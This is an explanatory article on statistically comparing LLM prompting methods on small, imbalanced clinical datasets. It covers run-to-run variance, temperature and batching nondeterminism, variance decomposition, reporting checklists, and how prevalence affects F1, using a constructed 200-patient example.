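# Comparing LLM Prompting Methods on Small, Imbalanced Clinical Datasets: Paired t-Tests, Wilcoxon Signed-Rank Tests and the Number of Runs

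## What a comparison of two prompts on clinical data produces

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. A prompt is the text a user gives it. Hospitals store much of their patient information as free text in clinic notes, discharge letters and radiology reports. Researchers now use language models to turn that text into data, such as whether a patient had a fever, whether a tumor shrank or whether a new drug caused diarrhea. The model often needs no special training for this. A researcher writes an instruction, attaches a note and records the answer.

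The wording of an instruction affects a model's answers, so many clinical studies compare prompting methods, which are fixed ways of asking a model to do a task. The simplest, the zero-shot prompt, contains only a description of the task. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* gives the example of a request to classify whether the patient in a text has a fever, followed by the text. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds several. A chain-of-thought prompt tells the model to reason step by step before answering.

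The choice of prompt can look important. *Automated RECIST tumor response classification through prompt-guided large language models* tested one model on 142 reports on how tumors had responded to treatment. The model classified 72% of them correctly with a zero-shot prompt and 81% with a chain-of-thought prompt and a vote over several sampled answers, a difference of about 13 reports.

Scoring a prompt requires correct answers to compare its output with. For *The Performance of Large Language Models in Extracting Intestinal Symptoms*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two trained raters read 1,000 chief complaints (short notes of why a patient came in) and mark six symptoms in each. The raters' agreement averaged 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and they settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. For *Decoding Complications*,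 which concerns free-text entries in stroke registries, two clinicians labeled 300 entries independently and then reached a consensus. This work is slow, and the labelers' time is expensive. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 1,000 complaints because of the practical limits of labeling by hand, and most clinical test sets are much smaller.

Once the reference labels are in place, the researchers send every patient's note through each prompt. A run is one pass of a prompting method over all the patients in the test set, and it gives one score. A second run of the same prompt may give a different score, because a language model usually chooses each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Researchers therefore often repeat each method, commonly three to ten times, and publish a table of each prompt's mean score and standard deviation, which measures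 how far the runs typically fall from their mean. They often report a p-value as well.

### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented to make the arithmetic easy to check. The test set has 200 patients, 30 of whom have the condition, so the prevalence (the share of positive cases) is 15%. Prompts A and B are each run five times on the same 200 patients.

Each run sorts the patients into four groups, and the table of those four counts is the confusion matrix. Here is the first run of prompt A:

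| | Patient has the condition | Patient does not |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 18 true positives (TP) | 12 false positives (FP) |
| Model answers "no" | 12 false negatives (FN) | 158 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of patients the model classifies correctly, here (18 + 158) / 200 = .880. Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, TP / (TP + FP), or 18 of 30. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model finds, TP / (TP + FN), which is also 18 of 30 in this run.

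A prompt can usually buy one of these last two with the other. In *Decoding Complications*, a revised prompt raised one model's recall from 83.3% to 92.9% while its precision fell from 95.3% to 91.9%. F1 puts both into a single number. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that sits close to the lower of the two, and it simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

The revised stroke prompt scored higher on this measure, 92.4% against 88.9%. In the constructed example, TP and FN always add up to 30, so F1 equals 2TP / (TP + FP + 30), and readers can calculate each score below from the two counts beside it.

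| Run | A: TP, FP | A: F1 | B: TP, FP | B: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18, 12 | .600 | 20, 12 | .645 |
| 2 | 17, 13 | .567 | 19, 12 | .623 |
| 3 | 19, 13 | .613 | 20, 11 | .656 |
| 4 | 18, 14 | .581 | 20, 14 | .625 |
| 5 | 17, 11 | .586 | 19, 13 | .613 |
| Mean | 17.8, 12.6 | .589 | 19.6, 12.4 | .632 |
| Standard deviation | | .018 | | .018 |

Is B better than A?

There is a decent case that B is better than A. B's mean is .043 higher, more than twice the standard deviation of either prompt, and B has the higher score in every row. But B finds only 1.8 more positive cases per run on average, with nearly the same number of false positives, and all ten runs use the same 30 positive patients. If two or three of those patients happen to have notes that suit B's wording, B will score higher every time on this test set, but it might not on the next one. A researcher may want to know whether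 B would keep beating A on these 200 patients, or whether it would beat A on similar, untested patients, which is what matters to a hospital choosing a prompt.

Researchers usually go further with a significance test, which starts from the null hypothesis that the two methods do not really differ. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers declare a difference when the p-value falls below .05. Declaring a difference where none exists is a Type I error, and when the methods do not differ, a sound test with that threshold produces one at most 5% of the time. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size. A test with low power will often miss a real improvement, so a large p-value from a small study is weak evidence that two prompts perform equally well.

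The data in the example are also paired. Each patient has one result under A and one under B, so a test can use the paired difference, which is one method's score minus the other's on the same patient. This helps because the effect of a badly written note that makes both prompts fail cancels out. Researchers can also pair runs, as the table does with run 1 of A and run 1 of B, but here those two runs share only their position in the list.

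### What published studies do

Researchers analyze tables like this one in different ways. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) is similar in size and structure to the constructed example. It concerns the effects of a drug for a rare neurological disorder, and has 183 entries to classify and several prompts, each run three times. The researchers reported accuracy as a mean and standard deviation over the runs. For precision, recall and F1, they used each entry's most common answer across the three runs. They then compared prompts with McNemar's exact test, which uses the number of entries that only one of the two prompts gets right.

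Two of the prompt versions for severe diarrhea defined the condition differently and scored F1 of .674 and .644. The published precision and recall imply 47 positive entries, of which the first version found 30 and the second 28. A difference of two entries therefore produced a gap of .03 in F1, which would look respectable in many results tables. The researchers concluded that their cohort was too small to resolve differences of the size they saw.

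*Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance* (2025) also used three runs but combined them differently. A case that the model answered correctly in two of the three runs scored 2/3, whereas the most-common-answer rule would have counted it as correct. The researchers compared prompts with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on these case-level scores. Zhang and colleagues, who used 1,000 complaints, mention no repeated runs in their methods and compared prompts across the six symptoms. No single prompt was best for every model. One version of Qwen3 did best without any role description in its prompt (an average F1 of .89 over the symptoms, against .78 for the zero-shot prompt), while a smaller version did far worse that way (.63 against .85).

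The best figures on how often studies take this care come from radiology. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, reviewed 246 studies published between the end of November 2022 and the end of 2024. Only 56 (22.8%) stated how many times they queried the model. Of those 56, 51 repeated their queries; 42 of the 51 explained how they combined the answers, and 28 analyzed how well the repeated answers agreed. The test sets were also small, with a median of 134 cases among the 109 studies that used radiologic cases.

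Unless a paper reports the number of attempts, a reader cannot tell whether a score comes from a single run or the best of several. In the constructed example, A's best run and B's worst run have the same F1, .613. A researcher who ran each prompt once could honestly have reported a tie from those two runs, or a gap of .089 from A's second run and B's third.

Suh and colleagues also looked at 82 studies that compared three or more "readers" (models or people), of which 15 adjusted their p-values for the number of comparisons. Without adjustment, if three independent comparisons each carry a 5% risk of a Type I error, the chance of at least one such error is about 14%, and with seven comparisons it is about 30%. The Rett syndrome researchers, who had declared a family of seven prompt comparisons in advance, used the Holm correction. It requires the smallest p-value to fall below .05/7, the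 next smallest below .05/6, and so on until one fails. Four of the radiology studies said they made no adjustment because their work was exploratory, which is reasonable as long as nobody later cites their p-values as confirmation.

The review covers only radiology and counts readers, so it applies to comparisons between prompts only by analogy. Its latest papers are from 2024. Suh and colleagues also point out that poor reporting of the language-model details does not make the rest of a study poor. Still, the reporting problem does not seem limited to radiology. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies of chatbots giving health advice and found that only one fully described the model version and none described the model's settings, such as temperature, in comprehensive detail.

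### What the reporting checklists ask for

Two checklists address the problem directly. MI-CLEAR-LLM, a list of the least that a study should report when it measures how accurate a language model is on healthcare tasks, first appeared in 2024, and Park (2024) already gave an item to how researchers handled stochasticity, the tendency of a model to answer the same input differently on different occasions. The current version is the 2025 update by Park, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports*. On repeated runs it asks authors for

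- the settings that control randomness, such as temperature;
- the number of querying attempts;
- the method of combining several responses, and the reason for choosing it;
- an analysis of how reliable the outputs were across attempts.

The third item, the rule for scoring repeated attempts, can substantially change a model's reported accuracy. Park and colleagues list several rules that researchers use: a majority vote, an average score, the first response only, or credit for a case if any attempt was right. Suppose a model makes three independent attempts at each case, with a 60% chance of being right each time. Its expected accuracy is 60% with an average score, about 65% with a majority vote, and about 94% with credit for any correct attempt. Readers therefore learn little from the number of runs if a study leaves out the rule.

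TRIPOD-LLM is broader. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) lists 19 main items and 50 subitems for studies that develop, tune or evaluate a language model in healthcare. The journal version dates from January 2025, but Gallifant and colleagues maintain the guideline as a living document. An expert panel is due to consider changes every three months, and the latest wording is on the project's website.

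The journal version covers repeated runs only indirectly. Item 6c covers how the researchers generated the text, including the consistency of outputs and settings such as seed (a number that fixes the random choices) and temperature, but no item requires the number of runs. For small, imbalanced datasets, TRIPOD-LLM is the more useful of the two because authors have to explain how they handled imbalanced data (item 5e), give the number of participants and of outcome events in each analysis (16d), and discuss statistical uncertainty (19b). In the constructed example, authors following item 16d would report the 30 positive cases as well as the total of 200.

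Checklists change reporting habits slowly, if at all. Suh and colleagues compared radiology papers from before and after July 25, 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online. The share that stated the number of attempts fell from 27.4% to 18.0%, but the drop could be due to chance, and many of the later papers must have been written before the guideline was available. New checklists continue to appear. Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026) published REFINE, which experts from several countries agreed on, in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research*.

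Neither MI-CLEAR-LLM nor TRIPOD-LLM has an item on which significance test to use or whether the test's data points should be runs or patients. Gallifant and colleagues state that TRIPOD-LLM covers reporting and does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A paper comparing prompts A and B could therefore report the temperature, the five runs, the averaging rule and the 30 positive cases, and satisfy both checklists on these points, whether its p-value was computed from ten F1 scores or from 200 patients.

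## Why the score changes: different patients and repeated runs

In the constructed example, prompt A's F1 ranges from .567 to .613 over five runs with the same prompt, model and 200 patients. Random sampling of words causes some of this variation, and other causes remain even when a researcher turns sampling off. The choice of patients also affects the score, but the spread between runs doesn't reflect this because every run uses the same patients.

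### Sampling and temperature

To pick its next token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores to probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Temperature, T, enters at the conversion:

probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) / sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j.

A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% for some patient at T = 1, the probabilities become 69% and 31% at T = 0.5, and the probability of "yes" approaches 100% as T approaches 0. At a temperature of exactly 0, the software takes the top-scoring token instead of sampling, which is called greedy decoding.

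A patient whose note clearly records the condition will therefore get the same answer in nearly every run, and most of the run-to-run variance comes from borderline patients. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) shows this pattern for Jev, a model that returns a probability with each verdict. Over five passes through one set of graded answers, 2.9% of the verdicts changed at least once. For every verdict that changed, the average probability of a positive verdict was between .4 and .6.

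At higher temperatures, a model's answers vary between runs for more patients. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested clinical agents (models that carry out tasks such as placing orders) with five identical runs on each of 50 task groups. It compared two temperatures using three measures of how much the runs diverged. The two temperatures gave different results in 100 comparisons, and in 96 of those the runs diverged at the higher temperature.

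### What temperature 0 leaves in place

Identical requests often get different answers even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The standard explanation now comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and it starts with rounding. The computer rounds each result to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the .1 is lost when the first sum is rounded, while .1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as .1.

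Thinking Machines Lab argues that language models can give different outputs for the same prompt mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a researcher can neither see nor control. Many accounts instead blame the parallel cores of a graphics chip, which may finish their work in a different order each time. The lab argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models, because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data gave exactly the same result each time.

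The resulting differences are tiny and change a token only when the two top scores are almost equal (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). So the predictions that change are again those for borderline patients. Long answers give more chances for a near-tie, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem most pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. Fixing the random seed does not help, because the seed does not affect the batch (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

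*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) has the cleanest test of the batching explanation. The task was to judge whether documents about blood glucose meters met a requirement, with the labels "satisfied", "not satisfied" and "cannot determine". Suzuki ran a model on a private server and sent it 70 prompts, five times each, from eight senders at once. With software that keeps the arithmetic independent of the batch, all five outputs for each prompt were identical to the byte. With that feature off and everything else the same, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on 5. A classification study scores only the label, so most of this variation would not affect its results. The feature made the run 18% slower.

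Few clinical researchers control the server that runs their model. Suzuki also sent the 70 prompts to 14 commercial deployments (models reached through a particular provider's service), five times on each of two days. Within a single day, ten of the 14 changed the label of at least one prompt. The probability that two runs gave a prompt different labels ranged from 0 to .137 across deployments. Eight deployments rejected a temperature setting of 0, and the four from Google accepted it but did not apply it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, through two services. It changed the label on 4 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's service and on none through Amazon's.

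A methods section that reports "temperature 0" may therefore describe a setting that the provider never applied. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing identifying details from clinical notes, requested temperature 0 for all five of its trials. But one of the models rejected the setting, the service offered no way to set a seed, and the results still varied.

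Greedy decoding can also give nearly the same score on every run. *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements* (2025) ran downloadable models at temperature 0, five times each. The standard deviation of accuracy and macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores) never exceeded .008 and was often 0. Classifying websites differs from reading clinic notes, but the output is a category in both cases.

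Providers also change their systems over time. One Google model in Suzuki's study labeled each prompt the same way in all five runs on a given day, but one or two labels differed between the two days even though the model's name stayed the same. A researcher who completes all the runs in one afternoon will miss this variation. Some requests also do not specify a version. For example, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the "latest" version of Jev in its main runs and did not log which version was used.

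### Examples and wording in the prompt

Researchers often pick the examples for a few-shot prompt at random from a pool of labeled notes. If they draw new examples for every run, the spread between runs includes the effect of the examples. If they use the same examples in every run, the spread leaves out that effect, and the standard deviation looks smaller than it would with new examples each time. Both designs are legitimate, but they estimate different things, and readers cannot tell from a standard deviation in a results table which one the researchers used.

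Changing a prompt's wording also changes the score. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of variation on one task. They had 14 models answer 222 clinical questions and support each claim with a word-for-word quotation from a guideline, then scored each model by the share of claims its quotations fully supported. They ran the identical setup three times, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 60.3%, 68.8% and 66.7%. They then changed one instruction, asking for a passage supporting every point of the claim instead of a short passage. Scores moved by between −4.8 and +18.3 percentage points relative to the first round, depending on the model.

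GPT-5.4 mini had the largest gain, 18.3 points, measured against its first baseline round. That round was the lowest of its three, and the gain over their average is 13.3 points. The first round was the lowest for ten of the 14 models, compared with about five expected by chance, so something other than independent sampling may have changed between rounds. For one Gemini model, the new instruction added 1.1 points, well within the 3.4-point range of its three identical baseline rounds. Most of the gains are probably real, but a single baseline run was not enough to measure their size reliably.

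Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, assigns a separate variance to each of these sources. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate learners' writing, with separate components for prompts, models and runs. In this analysis, agreement between repeated runs of one prompt supports conclusions about "a universe containing only this prompt and model". Five runs of prompt A show how A behaves but provide little evidence about how a paraphrase of A would behave.

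### The patients in the test set

Even if each of two prompts gave the same answers on every run, their ranking could flip on a new set of patients. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true/false questions without randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If each sampled question is equally likely to be one the model gets right or wrong, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of 5 from the choice of questions alone, so a gap of 2 is very weak evidence that one model is better.

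The law of total variance separates the two sources. Score a patient 1 if the method classifies them correctly and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the probability that it classifies patient i correctly in any one run. Then

variance of one score = variance of pᵢ across patients + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The variance of pᵢ reflects how much patients differ in difficulty. The run-to-run variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which for each patient is 0 if the method is always right or always wrong and largest, at .25, if it is right half the time. Averaging K runs divides the run-to-run variance by K but does not change the variance between patients. Averaging over N patients divides both by N.

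Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where pᵢ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance across questions is then 1/12 and the run-to-run variance is 1/6. Compared with a single run, two runs cut the total variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. More runs reduce it further, but never by more than two thirds in total.

Lowering the temperature can remove run-to-run variance without extra runs, but Miller advises against it unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. In the same example, for a one-word true/false answer, a model at temperature 0 always answers correctly when pᵢ is above one half and always answers incorrectly otherwise. The run-to-run variance vanishes, but the variance across questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run is unchanged, and repeating runs can no longer reduce any of it. A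 hospital that will use the model at temperature 0 should test it at that temperature.

These formulas treat patients as independent draws from a larger population, which is a simplification for consecutive patients at one clinic. They are also inaccurate if one patient contributes several notes, because the model tends to get those notes right or wrong together. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

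### The variance of a difference

A comparison of prompts needs the variance of the difference between them. For each patient, take B's probability of a correct answer minus A's. The between-patient variance is the variance of that paired difference across patients. The run-to-run variance is the sum of the two prompts' own run-to-run variances, since A's random choices are independent of B's. For N patients and K runs of each prompt,

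variance of the mean difference = (between-patient variance + run-to-run variance / K) / N.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, which measures how far the observed difference typically falls from the true one. Patients who are equally hard for both prompts add nothing to the between-patient variance.

For the constructed example, take a between-patient variance of .03 and a run-to-run variance of .02. Two perfectly repeatable prompts that disagreed on about 3% of patients would produce the first figure. The second would arise if each prompt tossed a coin on 4% of patients, or 8 of the 200, and never wavered on the rest. With N = 200:

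| Runs per prompt (K) | Standard error, same 200 patients | Standard error, new patients like them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0100 | .0158 |
| 3 | .0058 | .0135 |
| 5 | .0045 | .0130 |
| 10 | .0032 | .0126 |
| Unlimited | 0 | .0122 |

The middle column uses only the run-to-run variance and shrinks toward 0 with more runs. The right-hand column uses the whole formula and never falls below .0122. One run on 400 patients would give .0112, which is lower than any number of runs on 200 patients would give.

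In the example, A's accuracy averages .876 over its five runs and B's averages .886, a difference of .010. That is more than twice the standard error for the same 200 patients (.0045) but less than the standard error for new patients (.0130). So B is probably slightly more accurate than A on these patients, but it is unclear whether it would be on others. The formula applies to accuracy because it is a simple average over patients, while F1 needs other methods because it is a ratio of counts.

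Researchers can estimate both variances from their own data if they keep each patient's result in each run. For a patient whom a prompt gets right in 3 of 5 runs, the estimated run-to-run variance is (5/4) × .6 × .4 = .30. Averaging these estimates over patients for each prompt and adding the two averages gives the run-to-run variance. The between-patient variance is the variance of the patients' average differences minus 1/K of the run-to-run variance. In Wang's test with five answers per question, omitting this subtraction produced errors of about 70% even with 2,000 questions. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates of run-to-run variance based only on whole-run scores were about 500 times as variable as those based on individual questions.

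### Measurements of the two variances

Wang estimated these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks, and found that run-to-run noise in the paired difference is usually larger than between-question noise. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, with about 1,000 answers per model to each problem, the between-question standard error was typically less than half the run-to-run standard error. It was about a sixth of the run-to-run standard error for two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on software tasks. Prompt comparisons may resemble this last case, because two prompts given to one model should also behave alike on most patients.

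Where Wang's finding holds, repeated runs make comparisons more precise. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, about the size of many clinical test sets, the standard error of the difference between two typical models with accuracy near 50% is about 6 percentage points without pairing and 4 with it. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduce it to between 1 and 2 points.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, reached a much less encouraging figure. They ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each, mostly at a temperature of .3. They then computed a ceiling, the largest factor by which unlimited repetition could reduce the variance of a model's score:

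ceiling = 1 + run-to-run variance / variance across problems.

Its median was 1.34, and it ranged from 1.05 to 1.71. Unlimited runs would therefore narrow a confidence interval by about 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. On average, 79.7% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs, so there was little run-to-run variation to average out.

Much of the gap between the two studies comes from what they measured. Zhou and colleagues scored one model at a time, so their variance across problems includes the variance from problems that are hard for all models. Wang's pairing removes most of that. In the constructed example, a prompt with an accuracy of .88 has a total score variance of .88 × .12 = .106. Only about .01 of this is run-to-run variance, so the ceiling on the gain from repeated runs is 1.10. For the difference between the two prompts, the ceiling is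 1 + .02/.03 = 1.67. Repeated runs therefore barely improve the estimate of A's accuracy but improve the estimate of B's advantage noticeably more.

Temperature explains some of the remaining differences. Wang found that run-to-run noise was larger than between-question noise at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. But on a benchmark about predicting what code does, between-question noise was larger at 0.2, while the total noise was similar. This pattern follows from Miller's argument about lowering the temperature. Zhou and colleagues warn that their ceilings hold for only one benchmark at one temperature.

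### Does Wang's finding hold for yes/no clinical questions?

Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers right or wrong, mostly in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Models usually write much less text in clinical classification, which could make their output more repeatable.

Wang's finding seems likely to hold for open-ended health questions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, submitted 50 patients' questions three times each to two GPT models. Only about 62% to 65% of the clinical concepts that appeared in either of two repeated answers appeared in both, as did 17% to 18% of cited web pages. Clinicians care more about whether the advice changed. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that when three chatbots were asked respiratory questions twice, the two answers were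 clinically consistent in 94.0%, 89.3% and 84.7% of 150 pairs per chatbot. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports 90.0%, 83.3% and 73.3%, with only 30 pairs per chatbot.

For yes/no tasks, two runs of a prompt disagree on patient i with probability 2pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), so the prompt's run-to-run variance is half the share of patients on whom two runs disagree. If this share is the same for both prompts, it equals the run-to-run variance of the difference between them. Wang's finding then holds whenever the between-patient variance is smaller than this share.

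*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* tested five models three times each on 60 cases with two possible answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B never changed an answer. GPT-5 gave identical answers in 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90% and DeepSeek-R1 in 85%. Two DeepSeek-R1 runs therefore disagreed 10% of the time on average, so the difference between two prompts that each vary this much would have a run-to-run variance of about .10. The prompts would have to disagree consistently on roughly a tenth of the cases before differences between patients added more variance than repeated runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B, the estimated run-to-run variance is 0, so any remaining variance must come from the cases. Ethics cases are contentious by design, so extracting a documented symptom may well be more repeatable.

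Larger datasets show a similar spread. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested 13 models three times each on 1,273 questions. The share of questions a model answered the same way all three times ranged from 92.3% to 100%. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide twice whether to keep each of 1,131 research records. The decision changed for 94 of them (8.3%), but precision, recall and F1 hardly moved because the changes canceled out. Of the records that belonged in the review, 14 were kept only in the first run and 15 only in the second, so two runs can have nearly equal F1 scores even when many of their answers differ.

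The prompt can change how repeatable a model's scores are. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* had models score clinical summaries five times under several prompting methods. Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two ratings, ranged from .32 to 1.00. Mistral Large's kappa was .66 with a zero-shot prompt and .80 with a few-shot prompt, so the run-to-run variance measured for one prompt may not hold for the other.

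Agreement between runs is hard to interpret when one answer dominates. In *Comparative assessment of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 for structured ultrasound reporting*, three runs agreed completely on 81.4% and 84.2% of reports for the two models, yet kappa was .138 and −.005, because nearly every output fell into one class. Conversely, high percent agreement can hide changes among the few patients with the condition. In the constructed example, a prompt that always gave the same answer for each of the 170 patients without the condition but changed its answer for 10 of the 30 with it would still give identical answers for 95% of patients.

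So Wang's finding applies to some models and not to others. A model's repeatability isn't enough to tell which, because the between-patient variance also matters, and it depends on the two prompts being compared. If a model gives the same answers on every run, all five runs have the same score. In the constructed example, the standard error for new patients would then be .0122 after the first run, and the other four runs would not change it.

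## How few positive cases affect accuracy and F1

When few patients have the condition, a method can have high accuracy and still miss all of them. In the constructed example, a method that answers "no" for all 200 patients is right about the 170 without the condition, so its accuracy is 85%. Prompt A's first run finds 18 of the 30 positive cases but raises 12 false alarms, so it gives only six more correct answers and its accuracy is 88%.

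F1 clearly separates the two methods. The always-"no" method has no true positives, so its F1 is 0, while prompt A's first run has an F1 of .600. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is about .46 for the always-"no" method and .76 for prompt A.

Language models also tend to favor "no". Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SUP-MIMIC*, asked 13 models whether intensive-care patients had particular diagnoses. Every model scored 30 to 50 percentage points higher on patients without the diagnosis than on patients with it. One task used pairs of similar patients, only one of whom had the diagnosis. GPT-4o judged 68% of these patients correctly, but it judged both patients correctly in only 37% of pairs. Always answering "no" would be correct for 50% of patients and 0% of pairs.

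As Yu and colleagues argue, rare diagnoses inflate the accuracy of models that default to "no". But this does not explain their results. GPT-4o's accuracy was .48 on their ordinary single-patient task and higher on the balanced pairs, where defaulting to "no" should not have inflated it.

### How F1 changes with prevalence

F1 avoids the always-"no" problem, but it depends on how common the condition is. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the method correctly calls negative. If a method has sensitivity Se and specificity Sp, and the prevalence is π, then

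F1 = 2π·Se / (π(1 + Se) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)).

The table applies one method, with a sensitivity of .80 and a specificity of .90, to three groups of 200 patients.

| Prevalence | TP, FP | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80, 10 | .89 | .84 | .850 | .500 |
| 15% | 24, 17 | .59 | .68 | .885 | .850 |
| 5% | 8, 19 | .30 | .43 | .895 | .950 |

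The method has the same sensitivity and specificity in all three rows. F1 halves because, as prevalence falls, fewer patients have the condition and can be true positives, while more patients don't have it and can be false positives. Accuracy rises because it moves toward the specificity, which is higher than the sensitivity. At 5% prevalence, the method is still less accurate than always answering "no".

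F1 scores from studies with different prevalences are therefore hard to compare. Suppose a team adds positive cases until they make up half of its test set and reports an F1 of .84. In a clinic where 5% of patients have the condition, the same prompt would score about .43 with the same sensitivity and specificity.

The F1 of a method that always answers "yes" also depends on the prevalence π, since it equals 2π / (1 + π). It is .10 at 5% prevalence, .26 at 15% and .67 at 50%. An F1 of .60 is therefore well above this baseline in the constructed example, but it would be below it in a balanced test set.

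The positive class is sometimes the larger one. Shin, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting and Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Parkinson Disease Diagnosis*, tested models on 122 people, 99 of whom had the disease. A method that diagnosed everyone with Parkinson disease would have an F1 of .90 for the positive class. Its macro-F1, the study's main measure, would be .45.

Real tasks can also become harder as a finding becomes rarer. In *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms*, models trained on labeled Dutch doctors' notes did worse on chills (mentioned in 4.9% of notes) and confusion (3.1%) than on common symptoms. This may be partly because prevalence affects F1, but the models also had few examples of rare symptoms to learn from.

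When two prompts classify the same patients, the main problem is that each of the few positive cases has a large effect on the score. Prevalence does not give either prompt an advantage.

### The effect of a single patient

One more true positive would raise the F1 of prompt A's first run from .600 to .623, and one fewer false positive would raise it to .610. Either change would raise accuracy by .005.

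For a test set with P positive cases, one more true positive adds about

(2 − F1) / (TP + FP + P)

to F1, and one fewer false positive adds about F1 / (TP + FP + P). The denominator in the example is 18 + 12 + 30 = 60. With 2,000 patients and the same rates it would be 600, and one more true positive would add .0023.

Shin and colleagues gave seven language models ten clinical measurements per person, written as text, and had each model classify all 122 people 30 times. The best models had a macro-F1 of .987, compared with .960 for logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. These scores correspond to one and three errors, so the difference is two errors among 122 people.

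For each model, they had also tried eight or 16 combinations of prompt format and number of examples, and reported the one that scored highest on those same 122 people. When one person changes the score by more than .01, picking the best of 16 combinations can easily raise it by the equivalent of one or two more people classified correctly by chance.

### Why run scores are often not normally distributed

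F1 can take only certain values because it is calculated from whole numbers of patients. If a prompt's true positives vary between 17 and 19 and its false positives between 11 and 14, there are 12 possible combinations, and five runs can produce at most five of them.

In Shin and colleagues' study, four of the seven models labeled each person the same way in all 30 runs, so each of those models had 30 identical scores. LLaMA 3.1 8B changed its answer for only one person, whom it labeled as having Parkinson disease 17 times and as healthy 13 times, so its scores take only two values. If this person has the disease, as the published label suggests, the values are about .986 and .973. The 30 scores give hardly any information beyond how often the model chose each label for this person.

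F1 cannot exceed 1, so a prompt that scores close to 1 can lose much more than it can gain. Suppose a prompt never raises a false alarm and has a 95% chance of finding each of 30 positive cases in each run. About 21% of runs will have a perfect score, 34% will score .983 and 26% will score .966, while about 6% will score .93 or below. This distribution is skewed, with most scores near the top and a thin tail of lower scores. For a prompt that scores near 0, the tail extends toward higher scores.

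Skew in F1 is a small problem when a prompt finds a moderate share of the positive cases. In prompt A's first run, for example, one more true positive would raise F1 by .023 and one fewer would lower it by .024. Skew is a bigger concern when a prompt finds almost all the positive cases or almost none.

If a model answers "no" for every patient, its precision is 0 / 0, which is undefined. F1 calculated directly from the counts is still 0 as long as the test set contains a positive case, and many programs report 0. Other programs leave the run out or stop with an error.

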